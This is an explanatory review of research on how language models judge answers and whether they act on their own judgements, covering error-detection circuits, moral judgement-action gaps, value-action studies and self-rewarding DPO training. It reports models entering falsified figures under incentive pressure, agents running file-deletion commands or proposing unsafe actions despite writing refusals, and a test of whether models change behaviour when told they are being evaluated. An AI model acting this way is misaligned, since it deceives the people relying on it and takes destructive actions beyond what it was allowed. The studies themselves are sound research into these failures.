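A constant bias towards yes cannot explain the 40 per cent, because it would not change which of two answers scores higher. The tasks may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since one tested logic and the other obscure facts. Other work suggests that internal states often add little. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that including them improved error detection by 0.002 to 0.06 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's internal states predict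 its errors better than another model's states do. They did for factual questions on which the models disagreed, but not for mathematics, where self-judging may therefore draw on no information that another model lacks.

Neither the hidden facts nor the hidden verdicts are evidence of a hidden standard. Gekhman and colleagues trained their classifier on answers already labelled right or wrong, so the standard came from those labels. The model's internal states contained information that helped the classifier meet it.

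### Separate circuits for solving and checking

Researchers can also look for the parts of a network that do the judging. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, traced circuits in four small models that had to assess solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models caught 60 to 99 per cent of these errors. They relied heavily on "consistency heads", attention heads that compare the digits of the sum with the digits of the final answer. When the same mistake appeared in both places, so that Jane had 16 apples, these heads had no mismatch to detect, and accuracy in the weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B,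 fell to 12 per cent.

All four models did the sum correctly every time. But the correct result became readable only in the upper layers, while the checking took place in the middle ones. Information in this kind of network moves upwards through the layers, so a check in the middle cannot use a result from nearer the top unless the model first writes the result down and reads it back. This may be one reason written reasoning helps a judge. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the weakest model's internal state from layer 22 into layer 1, its detection of the repeated errors improved by around 81 per cent.

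Here the models generated and judged with separate circuits. This separation made their judgments worse, because the judging circuit used a cruder test instead of the better information in the generating circuit. The evidence covers only single-digit sums in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the tracing method is approximate and may miss parts of a circuit.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) examined five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on tasks that included grammar, sentence similarity, and preferences between answers. They report a "Latent Evaluator" in the middle and later layers that is shared across these tasks. Separate branches then turn its output into a rating or a yes-or-no verdict. This could explain why Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of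 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

Feldhus and colleagues tested this idea by recording the evaluator's activity during a prompt that led to a five-star rating and inserting it into a prompt that would normally lead to "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the verdict at least 99 per cent of the time on four of the five tasks. It often failed in the other models. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, it changed 97 per cent of verdicts on sentence similarity but under 1 per cent on logical inference. The researchers attribute the failures to the output branches, but acknowledge that the evaluator's activity might also depend on the format. The evidence for a clean division between evaluating and formatting is therefore convincing for Qwen2.5-7B but tentative for the other models.

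They also switched the evaluator off. Judgement collapsed, and in four models scores on knowledge tests generally fell less than when they removed an equally large random set of components, though Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical knowledge still fell from 78 to 48 per cent. Gemma-3-12B's score fell far more than it did after random removal, from 79 to 18 per cent. On a test of pure recall, which is closer to generating, both Gemma models did worse, while Qwen and Llama showed no losses. Generating and judging therefore seem to share more components in some model families than in others.

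Other results suggest that generating and judging are partly separate and partly overlapping abilities. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a number puzzle and found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its answers. Chen and colleagues found that teaching a model to verify its own answers also made it better at producing them, as one would expect if the two abilities share some components.

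If generating and judging used the same circuits until the final step, most disagreements between them would come from how that step turned a single evaluation into words. Judging would mostly repeat the evaluation used in generating, and changing the format should remove much of the gap. Separate circuits would make it possible for the judge to have a separate standard, but would not show that it has one, because the extra circuit might contain only a crude check, like the consistency heads, or a bias.

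Bertolazzi and colleagues gave the judge access to what the generator had computed. Their transplant suggests a more direct test, which runs in the other direction. An experimenter looking for a standard could insert the judge's evaluation into the model while it is writing an answer or choosing an action. If the model's choices then moved towards the judge's ranking on many unrelated subjects, the generator would have been able to follow that ranking all along. But where the two roles share components, the intervention could disturb the generator's skills as well as its preferences, so the experimenter would also have to check that the generator could still do the task.

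## When models act against their own moral judgement

In the hospital scenario, lack of skill can't explain why a model enters a waiting time it judged wrong. The cause may be less time to think, a difference between the prompts, or chance. But the model may also act on something other than the standard it applies as a judge, which in a person would be weakness of will. The mismatch between people's moral judgements and their actions has been a central problem of moral psychology since Augusto Blasi reviewed the evidence in 1980. The most controlled test for such a mismatch in language models is Reblitz-Richardson's study of October 2026.

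### The same choice from outside and from inside

Claude wrote half of the study's 248 main scenarios, and GPT wrote the other half. In each one, something makes it advantageous to break a moral norm. It may be a target to meet, a user who keeps objecting, a quick but prohibited tool, loyalty to a group, or a benefit at the expense of someone who is absent. Every scenario offers at least one option that keeps the norm and one that breaks it, and most add a neutral option, such as asking for an extension.

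Reblitz-Richardson gave the model each scenario in two separate conversations, with the same facts in the same order. For a judgement, the model is asked what Dana should choose and reasons before answering. For an action, it is told that it is Dana and must reply with only the letter of an option. Each scenario had nine judgements and 32 actions, with the letters reshuffled for every action. A scenario shows a gap if the model's judgement is stable and favours an acceptable option, but most of its 32 actions break the norm.

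OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true average of thirty-eight minutes. But when it played Dana, it entered twenty-nine in 20 of 32 runs.

On its own, this result could just mean that "you" and "Dana" lead to different answers, so each scenario has a twin without the pressure. In the hospital's twin, there is no bonus or threat to three jobs, and Dana's director mentions a new tracking system instead. The options are the same, but in most of its answers OLMo-3 no longer entered the false figure. The state board can also ask for the raw log files at any time in the twin, whereas nobody outside the office has seen them in the original. This twin therefore removes some of the secrecy as well as the reward.

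In another control, the prompt orders the model to take the norm-breaking option. This shows how large a gap the test measures when the prompt clearly pushes the model to act against its judgement. Without this control, a result of "no gap" would mean little. Three rewordings of each third-person version test whether the model's judgement stays the same when the wording changes.

### How large the gap is

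Many scenarios could not show OLMo-3 acting against its own judgement. Of the 208 main scenarios in the four families that counted towards the main test, 74 dropped out because the model's judgement was unstable and 38 because it gave in to the pressure too rarely. In 22 more, it broke the norm but also judged that breaking it was right. The remaining 74, plus some variants and a few scenarios from the fifth family, formed a set of 136.

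On this set, OLMo-3 mostly acted against its judgement in 19 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 10 per cent without the pressure and 58 per cent under orders. Comparing each scenario with its twin gives a difference of 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 19 points, so this measure alone hardly rules out chance. The 19 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how often OLMo-3 acts against its judgement in general, because Reblitz-Richardson selected the scenarios partly by how the model had acted in them.

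A majority count also discards information, since 17 false entries out of 32 count the same as 32. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also measured the average probability that the model gave to the norm-breaking option:

| Scenarios | When acting | When judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 136, with pressure | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| All 136, without pressure | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 67 with the firmest judgements, with pressure | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
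| The same 67, without pressure | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Before rounding, the pressure adds 0.054 to the gap across the whole set (interval 0.021 to 0.086). It adds 0.079 (0.029 to 0.128) in the 67 scenarios where the model favoured the same option under all four wordings of the judgement question.

This rise suggests that random judgements did not produce the gap. OLMo-3's judgements were noisy, and rewording the question changed the option it favoured in 30 per cent of scenarios. If the model has no view about a scenario, and its judgement and action are both coin tosses, then a quarter of the time it will judge the honest option right and take the dishonest one, which looks like a conflict. But four coin tosses all agree only one time in eight, so requiring four matching judgements would remove most such scenarios. The gap should then have shrunk if those scenarios had produced it.

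The size of the increase is less informative. The two intervals overlap, and the selection used judgements about the pressured versions but not their twins, which could by itself widen the difference between them. With just 43 pairs left, the firmest scenarios gave only 0.05 on the majority count, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.23. The safe conclusion is that noisy judgements do not explain the gap.

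### Giving the judge no time to think

Even without any pressure, OLMo-3 gave the norm-breaking option a probability of 0.28 when acting and 0.16 when judging. Part of the reason is that the judge could reason before answering and the actor could not. In a further test on the same 136 scenarios, Reblitz-Richardson had the judge, like the actor, reply with only a letter. The gap was then 0.084 with pressure and 0.055 without it.

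This is close to the matched-conditions test described earlier. Taking away the judge's reasoning removed more than half of the raw gap of 0.18, which means that much of the apparent conflict between judgement and action was a difference between a considered answer and a quick one. But with equal time and the same options, the incentive still moved the model's choice as Dana more than its judgement about Dana, by 0.030 (0.006 to 0.053).

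On a larger set of 586 scenarios, which Reblitz-Richardson did not select by any model's behaviour, the pressure added only 0.018, while an order to break the norm moved the same model by about 0.50. OLMo-3 is therefore far from ignoring its judgement whenever there is something to gain, but the average includes scenarios like the hospital one, where it usually entered the false figure.

### One set of weights, two training recipes

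Reblitz-Richardson ran the letter-only test on four more models. The "added by pressure" column shows how much larger the gap was with the pressure than without it, and the last column shows how far an order to break the norm moved the model:

| Model | Post-training by | Added by pressure | 95% interval | Under orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Ai2 | 0.018 | 0.008 to 0.029 | 0.50 |
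| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.036 | 0.62 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Ai2 | 0.001 | −0.007 to 0.010 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | −0.008 | −0.023 to 0.009 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning off | OpenAI | −0.001 | −0.011 to 0.008 | 0.50 |

The most informative comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, which share a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and differ only in their post-training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the gap and Tulu 3 does not, with a difference of 0.027 (0.017 to 0.037). Post-training therefore determined whether an incentive changed the model's actions more than its judgements.

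Tulu 3 showed no gap even after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of its post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The cause therefore probably lies early in the two recipes, but they differ in their data, methods and prompt formats, and the study doesn't show which of these matters. The result for Qwen2.5 is also less clear than the table suggests. It may have a gap in the scenarios that tempted it most, but there were only 47 of them and the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

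A model can show no gap between action and judgement and still give in to pressure. Suppose an incentive raises the probability of the norm-breaking option by 0.10 both when the model acts and when it judges. The incentive adds nothing to the gap, because it shifts the judgement as much as the action. The model's own judgements would then be poor training data for correcting the behaviour, because the incentive also makes them more lenient towards it.

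The study also followed OLMo-3 and Tulu 3 through DPO, the update that self-rewarding training also uses. The gap without pressure grew in both models, from 0.021 to 0.033 in OLMo-3 and by 0.017 in Tulu 3, while the gap added by pressure changed little. The preferences came from the developer's data rather than the models' own verdicts, but the result shows that preference training can widen the gap between how a model acts and how it judges.

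Reblitz-Richardson's simplest explanation is that post-training teaches a model to pursue whatever goal it finds in the prompt. A model told "You are Dana" takes on Dana's reasons to want the bonus, whereas a model acting as judge reads about the same bonus without the goal of getting it. On this account, the model can have the same moral standard in both roles, and its habit of pursuing goals interferes only when it acts.

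### What thinking first does to the choice

If models act against their moral judgement because they act quickly, thinking first should help. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by having the two models with a gap reason about what was at stake before they chose. In a control condition, the models instead restated the situation in detail, with the same 512-token limit, to check whether any benefit came from the extra text alone.

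Compared with the restatement, moral reasoning lowered the probability of the norm-breaking option by 0.077 in OLMo-3 and by 0.350 in Llama-3.1. The models faced different scenarios, and OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for Llama-3.1, so these figures are not evidence that reasoning works better in Llama-3.1.

Reasoning reduced norm-breaking about as much when nothing was at stake as it did under pressure. Under pressure, OLMo-3's probability of breaking the norm after reasoning was 72 per cent of its probability after the restatement, and with nothing at stake it was 73 per cent. For Llama-3.1 the figures were 30 and 32 per cent. In OLMo-3, adding one sentence that named the norm, without any reasoning, produced about a third of the reduction. Reasoning may therefore work partly by stating which norm applies.

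In nearly all these scenarios, the option that kept the norm was also the less harmful one, so prioritizing people and prioritizing rules would have moved a model's choices the same way. Reblitz-Richardson separated the two with 264 new scenarios in which a written rule requires approval before acting, but waiting for approval lets an absent person suffer a loss. The model could follow the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss with nothing to gain, or contact the approver, which respects the rule but comes too late to help.

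Reasoning made all three models tested less likely to protect the absent person:

- OLMo-3's probability of protecting the person fell by 0.076, and its probability of following the rule rose by 0.123.
- Llama-3.1's probability of protecting the person fell by only 0.050, about a seventh of the effect of reasoning in the earlier scenarios. It moved towards contacting the approver, not towards simply following the rule.
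- GPT-OSS-20B protected the person in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning, but in 65 with it. Of the 44 cases where it switched directly between protecting the person and following the rule, 42 were switches to the rule.

GPT-OSS-20B's separate judgements matched its reasoned choice rather than its quick one in 25 of 31 clear cases. Deliberation brought its actions closer to its judgement, as it had with the other models, but many people would reject that judgement. Reblitz-Richardson, the only person to review any of these scenarios, chose to protect the absent person in nine out of ten.

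The result for Llama-3.1 is consistent with a judgement that takes into account the person's loss as well as the rule. But the two sets of scenarios differ in more than whom the rule protects, so the smaller effect might have another cause.

### When reasoning seems to widen the gap

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about deliberation. Its framework, VALDI, uses 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. The model first selects which of ten basic values, such as security, achievement or benevolence, good advice should encourage or discourage. It then writes the advice, either at once or after four steps of reasoning, and another model labels the values in the text.

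GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it answered immediately and 0.422 when it reasoned first, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.30. On a smaller sample, reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by about 0.04, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.02.

The two studies measure different things. VALDI treats a reply that leaves out a value as neutral about it. If a model judges that advice about a job offer should encourage security, achievement and benevolence, but then writes a reply that deals only with security, VALDI records two mismatches, even though the reply opposes neither missing value. Rakshit and colleagues found that GPT-4o often raised values such as power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of the reply. If reasoning leads a model to concentrate on what matters most, its score can fall even when its advice doesn't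 conflict with its judgement.

VALDI also had no equivalent of the restatement task, so it cannot separate the effect of moral reasoning from that of a longer text. Its result still suggests that writing a paragraph of principled reasoning does not guarantee that the principles will shape the answer.

### Actions and second statements

In other studies of the gap, the "action" is often another statement. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models how much they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic such as health or work. The models then chose between two short texts, one written to express the value and one to reject it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, disagreed with "social power" in the context of health in Nigeria but picked the text that expressed it.

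The size of this gap depends heavily on how it is counted. Shen and colleagues' main score ranges from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect. This score leaves out the many cases where the model agreed with the value both times. Counted directly, the two answers conflicted in only 14 to 19 per cent of cases. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with a value and then chose the text that expressed it. A general tendency to choose such texts could therefore explain most of its low score.

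Some of these conflicts may not be real. One model endorsed loyalty in the context of religion in the United States, but chose a text about publicly criticising fellow members when one disagrees with them. A person could value loyalty in general and still think that such criticism is right in particular cases.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) has the same difficulty. Huang, Qin and colleagues gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on Reddit posts, with each option representing a different value. In one post, a separated mother complains that her son's father is taking the boy to meet a new partner at a bouncy-castle party. The options include insisting on being consulted, proposing a meeting and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy himself.

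The models' questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with the values behind their choices (0.32, where 1 is a perfect match), and the figure for 47 people was not much higher (0.41). Yet the models' average choices matched the people's almost perfectly (0.99). Given this agreement, the weak link to the questionnaire may have more to do with the two tests than with a failure to act on values. For example, proposing a meeting is sensible advice regardless of the value it represents, so people and models may choose it for that reason.

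*Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, by Chen, Yu and Hu, likewise treats answers to a questionnaire about accepting data sharing as the action. These three studies can show that a model's statements are inconsistent, but not whether it does what it judges wrong. VALDI comes closer to testing this because it has models write advice, which chatbots also do for their users.

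Reblitz-Richardson describes an experiment in *When Agents Act* (Strakhov and Claude, 2025), whose second author is Anthropic's model. Nine models were first asked what should happen in a dilemma about AI ethics, and then faced the same dilemma as agents with tools they could call. They reversed their choice in 47.6 per cent of 351 pairs. More of the changes were towards intervening less (48.5 per cent) than towards acting more boldly (36.5 per cent), and not all of them were towards worse behaviour.

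That study took only one answer in each role and did not check how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question twice, so chance could account for many of the reversals. A model that picks one of two options 70 per cent of the time in both roles will give different answers in 42 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though there is no gap between the roles. This is the main reason to trust Reblitz-Richardson's much smaller figures more, even though the models there only picked a letter and did not actually send a false report.

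Tests of software agents come closest to examining actions with real consequences. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, models often recognise, when asked, that a command to delete every file on a computer is dangerous, but may run such commands when working as agents. *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* describes agents that write a refusal and still propose the unsafe action. In the deletion case, the agent may not notice the danger during the task, and so fail to apply what it knows. An agent that writes a refusal has evidently noticed something, which looks more like a real conflict between judgement and action, but the refusal may also be a stock phrase unconnected to the action.

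### The model's own standard or the expected answer

Even if a model really did act against its moral judgement, this would not show that the judgement expresses the model's own standard. People who answer questionnaires often say what they think others want to hear. A model might similarly have learned from its training text and its raters to give answers that people approve of.

Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this idea, that a model just copies what it predicts people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a person who may be anyone from a stranger to a relative. The models judged whether it is right to report the crime, predicted whether people would, and decided whether they would themselves. They nearly always judged reporting to be right, but predicted that people would report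 much less often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. Their own decisions were closer to their judgements of what is right. When the culprit was a best friend who had broken into a house, o3-mini cited justice in judging what was right and loyalty in predicting what people would do.

But the socially approved answer to a question about crime is also that one should report it and would. So the study separates what models call right from what they expect people to do, but not from what they expect people to approve of.

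Other findings fit the expected-answer view fairly well. Huang, Qin and colleagues found that the ten models' choices in the Reddit scenarios were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, even though American companies had developed five of the models and Chinese companies the other five. Individual people's choices varied widely. A shared idea of acceptable advice would produce this pattern, but each model could still hold that standard as its own, just as people raised in one culture can sincerely hold the same values. Huang, Qin and colleagues also told four of the models which value to look for, and the models picked the matching option 88.7 per cent of the time on average, so a model can apply a standard competently without holding it.

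Expressions of doubt are not a reliable guide either. In *Crocodile Tears*, a study from Harvard's Ash Center, four models rated tragic trade-offs as very difficult and then made the same choice in almost every trial. Co-author David Kidd told Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) that the ambivalence appears to be "purely superficial". That conclusion may be too hasty, since people can agonise over a decision and still make it the same way every time. But if a model says a choice is hard and this has no visible effect on how it chooses, the statement is poor evidence of a struggle between values.

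If the judgements were a performance for an audience, they might change when the model was told it was being tested. Reblitz-Richardson told OLMo-3 that the scenarios belonged to an internal safety evaluation. This lowered the gap without pressure by about 0.01 on one set of scenarios and had no detectable effect on how much pressure widened the gap. The result is weak evidence against a performance, because a model could have learned to give the approved answer to everyone.

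An experimenter could test the expected-answer view more directly by also asking the model which option most people would approve of. The useful scenarios are those where the model's own verdict differs from this prediction. If the verdict differed in the same direction across many rewordings and subjects, it would be hard to explain as the expected answer. The experimenter could also vary the audience, for example by telling the model that the reader values initiative, or obedience. If the verdict changed to match the reader's values, it would not reflect any stable standard.

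Reblitz-Richardson proposes another test, which pairs each scenario containing the approval rule with a second version where the rule protects the absent person and the rest of the story stays the same. If a model's verdict always changed sides with the rule, the model would be applying whatever rule the prompt contained. Respect for rules can also be a standard that a model holds consistently, but training the model on those verdicts would strengthen its obedience to whoever writes the rules, not its concern for the people they affect.

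## Training a model on its own verdicts

Self-rewarding training uses a model's own verdicts to update its policy. Yuan and colleagues, who introduced the procedure in January 2024, published the judge's instructions and explained where its training examples came from. Readers can use these details to investigate whose standard the judge was applying, which the model's test scores alone would not show.

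### From four answers to one training pair

Yuan and colleagues started from a base model, Llama 2 70B, and prepared it with two sets of "seed" examples. One contained 3,200 human-written replies from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and taught the model to follow instructions. The other contained 1,630 examples of grading and taught it to act as a judge. Each round of self-rewarding training then had five steps:

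1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the experimenters average the grades.
4. They pair the answer that has the highest average with the one that has the lowest, and drop the pair if the two averages are equal.
5. They train the model on these pairs with DPO, and the new model starts the next round.

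The judge follows a written guide and adds up to five points for each answer. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. The fourth point requires a comprehensive, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective. The fifth requires an expert answer that fits the question perfectly and contains nothing superfluous.

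Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap from dripping, and the model's answers get these invented grades:

| Answer | Three grades | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| C | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| D | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |

A becomes the winning answer, D becomes the losing one, and the experimenters discard B and C. DPO then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π′(w)/π(w)) − log(π′(l)/π(l))])

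- w is the winning answer and l is the losing one.
- π and π′ are again the old and new policies. The old one is DPO's unchanged copy of the starting model.
- log(π′(w)/π(w)) measures how much training has raised the probability of the winning answer. The other logarithm does the same for the losing answer.
- β sets how much a given change in these probabilities counts. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.
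- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the result is near 0 and small when it is near 1.

Suppose the unchanged copy gives A a log-probability of −120 and D, which is much shorter, −100. At the start of training, π′ equals π, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, A has risen to −115 and D has fallen to −105. The difference in the brackets is now 5 − (−5) = 10. Multiplying by β gives 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss has fallen to 0.31.

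D is still about 22,000 times as probable as A, down from about 485 million times. DPO rewards a change in the relative probabilities, so the loss can fall a long way before the order reverses. DPO also ignores the size of the difference in grades, so a pair with averages of 4.33 and 4.00 would have the same effect as A and D.

The improvement depended on the losing answers. When Yuan and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate 11,254 answers it had given full marks, it did no better than the model trained only on the human-written replies.

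### What improved

Yuan and colleagues tested the model after the seed training and after each of two self-rewarding rounds. GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 805 requests with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. They also measured how often the model, acting as judge, put two answers in the same order as human raters had.

| Training so far | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average length (characters) | Judge's agreement with people |
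|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written replies only | – | – | 65.1% |
| Replies and grading examples | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| One self-rewarding round | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Two self-rewarding rounds | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the improvement. They also rated answers to 50 requests themselves in a blind comparison, and the later models again had a larger advantage over the starting model. But between the seed training and the last round, the model's score fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 35.5 to 31.9 per cent on a test of factual questions.

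In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and also measured a win rate corrected for answer length. Over three rounds, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.1 to 28.4 per cent, but the corrected one rose only from 23.5 to 24.0 per cent. The average answer nearly doubled in length. For this model, at least, longer answers account for almost all of the apparent improvement.

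The guide rewards comprehensive answers but not length itself, and it reserves the fifth point for answers with nothing superfluous. The growth in length might therefore reflect the judge favoring longer answers without being told to. Claude 2 may also have contributed, because Yuan and colleagues used its comparisons to decide when to stop training, and it may have favored longer answers too.

### Whose standard the judge applied

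The judge's agreement with people rose by 16.6 points, with 13.6 coming from the grading examples and 3.0 from the self-rewarding rounds.

To make the grading examples, Yuan and colleagues took requests for which people had already ranked several replies. The model graded each reply and explained its grade, and the researchers kept its gradings only if the scores put the replies in the same order as the human ranking. They tested the model's grading against other human rankings from the same collection, so the test measured only agreement with people. If the model had begun to apply a different standard of its own, its score would probably have fallen.

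A second experiment left out the grading examples, which were based on human rankings. The model then tended to grade answers 4, so few pairs had different grades and could be used for training. It produced 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 for the model that had seen the grading examples. It still improved, but it fell far behind the other model.

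The format of the guide mattered even more. Yuan and colleagues also tried an older guide with very similar criteria, which asked the judge to choose one of five described levels of quality. With this guide, the model trained only on human-written replies agreed with people on 26.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 65.1 per cent with the guide that added up points. Ties may explain part of the low figure, but the correlation between the model's rankings and the human ones was also slightly negative. If the model had a firm standard of its own, a change of format should not reverse its ranking.

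The standard in this study therefore came mostly from the human raters and whoever wrote the guide. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the last 3 points came from the model getting better at following instructions, including the instructions for grading, which is a simpler explanation than the model making a contribution of its own.

In a later study of mathematics, the judge's standard also came from outside the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model compare individual steps of a solution instead of grading whole answers. At each step it wrote six candidates, compared them in pairs, and learned from the candidates with the most and the fewest wins. They taught it to judge with verdicts on which OpenAI's o1 agreed with another model, which they had trained on an existing set of labelled solution steps.

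Over three rounds, this method raised the average score of a 72-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks from 55.9 to 60.6 per cent. Grading whole answers lowered the average from 57.1 to 55.8. These averages exaggerate the contrast, because two of the benchmarks are competitions with just 30 and 40 problems. The whole fall comes from three fewer right answers on these two, and most of the rise comes from eight more right answers on them.

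### Moving the judge's ranking into the generator

In 2023, Li and colleagues tried to close the gap between generating and judging directly, without any labels. Their "consistency fine-tuning" collects a model's answers and its verdicts on them, keeps only the cases in which the two agree, and trains the model in both roles on those cases. Three rounds raised the consistency of Alpaca-30B from 65.1 to 94.1 per cent. Training on all the cases, including the disagreements, had no such effect.

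With this filter, the judge can reject an answer but not replace it. Suppose a model flatters its users in seven replies out of ten, and its judge rejects all seven. Training on the three candid replies that remain makes the model more candid. Filtering can therefore teach a model to meet its judge's standard more often, provided that the generator already meets it sometimes.

Something similar may have happened when Alpaca had to write in a given persona. Before training, the judge was right 81.7 per cent of the time, while the generator succeeded 41.8 per cent. One round of training raised the generator's score to 77.7 per cent. On an arithmetic task that required planning, however, the generator's accuracy rose from 44.1 to 63.1 per cent after the first round and fell to 47.5 per cent after the third, even though consistency had reached 97 per cent by then.

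In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues tested both directions of influence separately. Their main method trains the judge to rank answers as the generator does. A variant trains the generator to follow the judge. Neither uses correctness labels in its training loss. The table shows the correlation between the two roles in Gemma-2-2B:

| Task | Before training | Judge follows generator | Generator follows judge |
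|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 76.4 | 94.2 | 87.1 |
| Synonyms | 58.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 |
| Trivia | 19.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |

On the category task, following the judge also made the generator more accurate, but on trivia it made the generator much worse. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the judge's ranking may not contain enough information to reshape the generator's probabilities.

The variant's design may be partly responsible. It compares answers to different questions, so it could require "fruit" after a phrase about olives to be more probable than "mammal" after a phrase about poodles. It also uses raw probabilities, without correcting for how common each word is.

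The method that Rodriguez and colleagues published in July 2026, called FLORA, avoids both problems. It compares only answers to the same question, and it uses the frequency-corrected generator score. If the judge prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, and s is the corrected score, the main part of the loss is

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)).

This has the same form as the DPO loss, but it uses the correction instead of comparing the model with an unchanged copy of itself.

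Rodriguez and colleagues measured how well the generator's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On programming problems, FLORA raised Gemma-4-31b-it's score to 94.2, 7.3 points above the best earlier method. The correlation between the generator and the judge reached 76.3, beating the best earlier method by 27 points. The judge also became more accurate on programming and on following instructions, but slightly less accurate on the category task. They did not show any effect on the answer the model would give first.

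Unlike *RankAlign*, FLORA uses outside labels, in two ways. Extra terms in the loss train both roles directly on labelled answers. The labels also filter the judge's preferences, so that a labelled answer can win a comparison only if it is correct and lose only if it is incorrect. The judge's ranking can therefore push the policy in a new direction only when at least one of the two answers has no label; otherwise, the labels alone would push it the same way.

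Training on the labels alone gave lower generator scores than FLORA in five of the six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, Qwen-3.5-9B on programming, training on the labels alone scored 94.1 and the better version of FLORA scored 88.9. In the other five, some of FLORA's advantage may come from learning by comparison rather than from the judge. Training a copy of the model on the same pairs, ranked by the labels instead of the judge, would separate the two effects.

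### When the verdict and the probabilities disagree

DPO training also creates a second verdict, which can be read from the model's probabilities. The implicit reward, β · log(π′(y)/π(y)), measures how far training has raised the probability of an answer. In the dripping-tap example, A has an implicit reward of 0.5 and D has −0.5, so the implicit reward ranks A above D even if nobody asks the model for a grade.

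Zhou and colleagues compared this implicit reward with the grades that Mistral-7B gave during self-rewarding training. In every round, the two disagreed on about half of the pairs, both those the model had just been trained on (48 to 50 per cent) and new ones (50 to 52 per cent).

A coin toss would also disagree with the implicit reward half the time, so the judge's disagreement isn't strong evidence that it adds information rather than only echoing the policy. When Zhou and colleagues tested the judge on pairs with a known better answer, it was right only about half the time.

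The result on pairs from the previous round supports the same conclusion. DPO had trained the model to favour the answers that the earlier judge preferred, so the implicit reward should largely repeat those preferences. If the new judge disagrees with the implicit reward on half the pairs, it is reversing about half of the previous round's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge either improved and corrected its mistakes or had not learned to judge well. Its near-chance accuracy supports the second explanation, and a judge like that would pass the independence test but fail the stability test.

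For this model, the implicit reward, which requires no written verdict, worked better than the model's own grades. This reward is higher for answers that earlier training had already made more probable. When Zhou and colleagues used it to choose the winning answers, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.7 to 14.2 per cent over three rounds. When they used the judge's grades, the rate started and ended at about 10.7 per cent.

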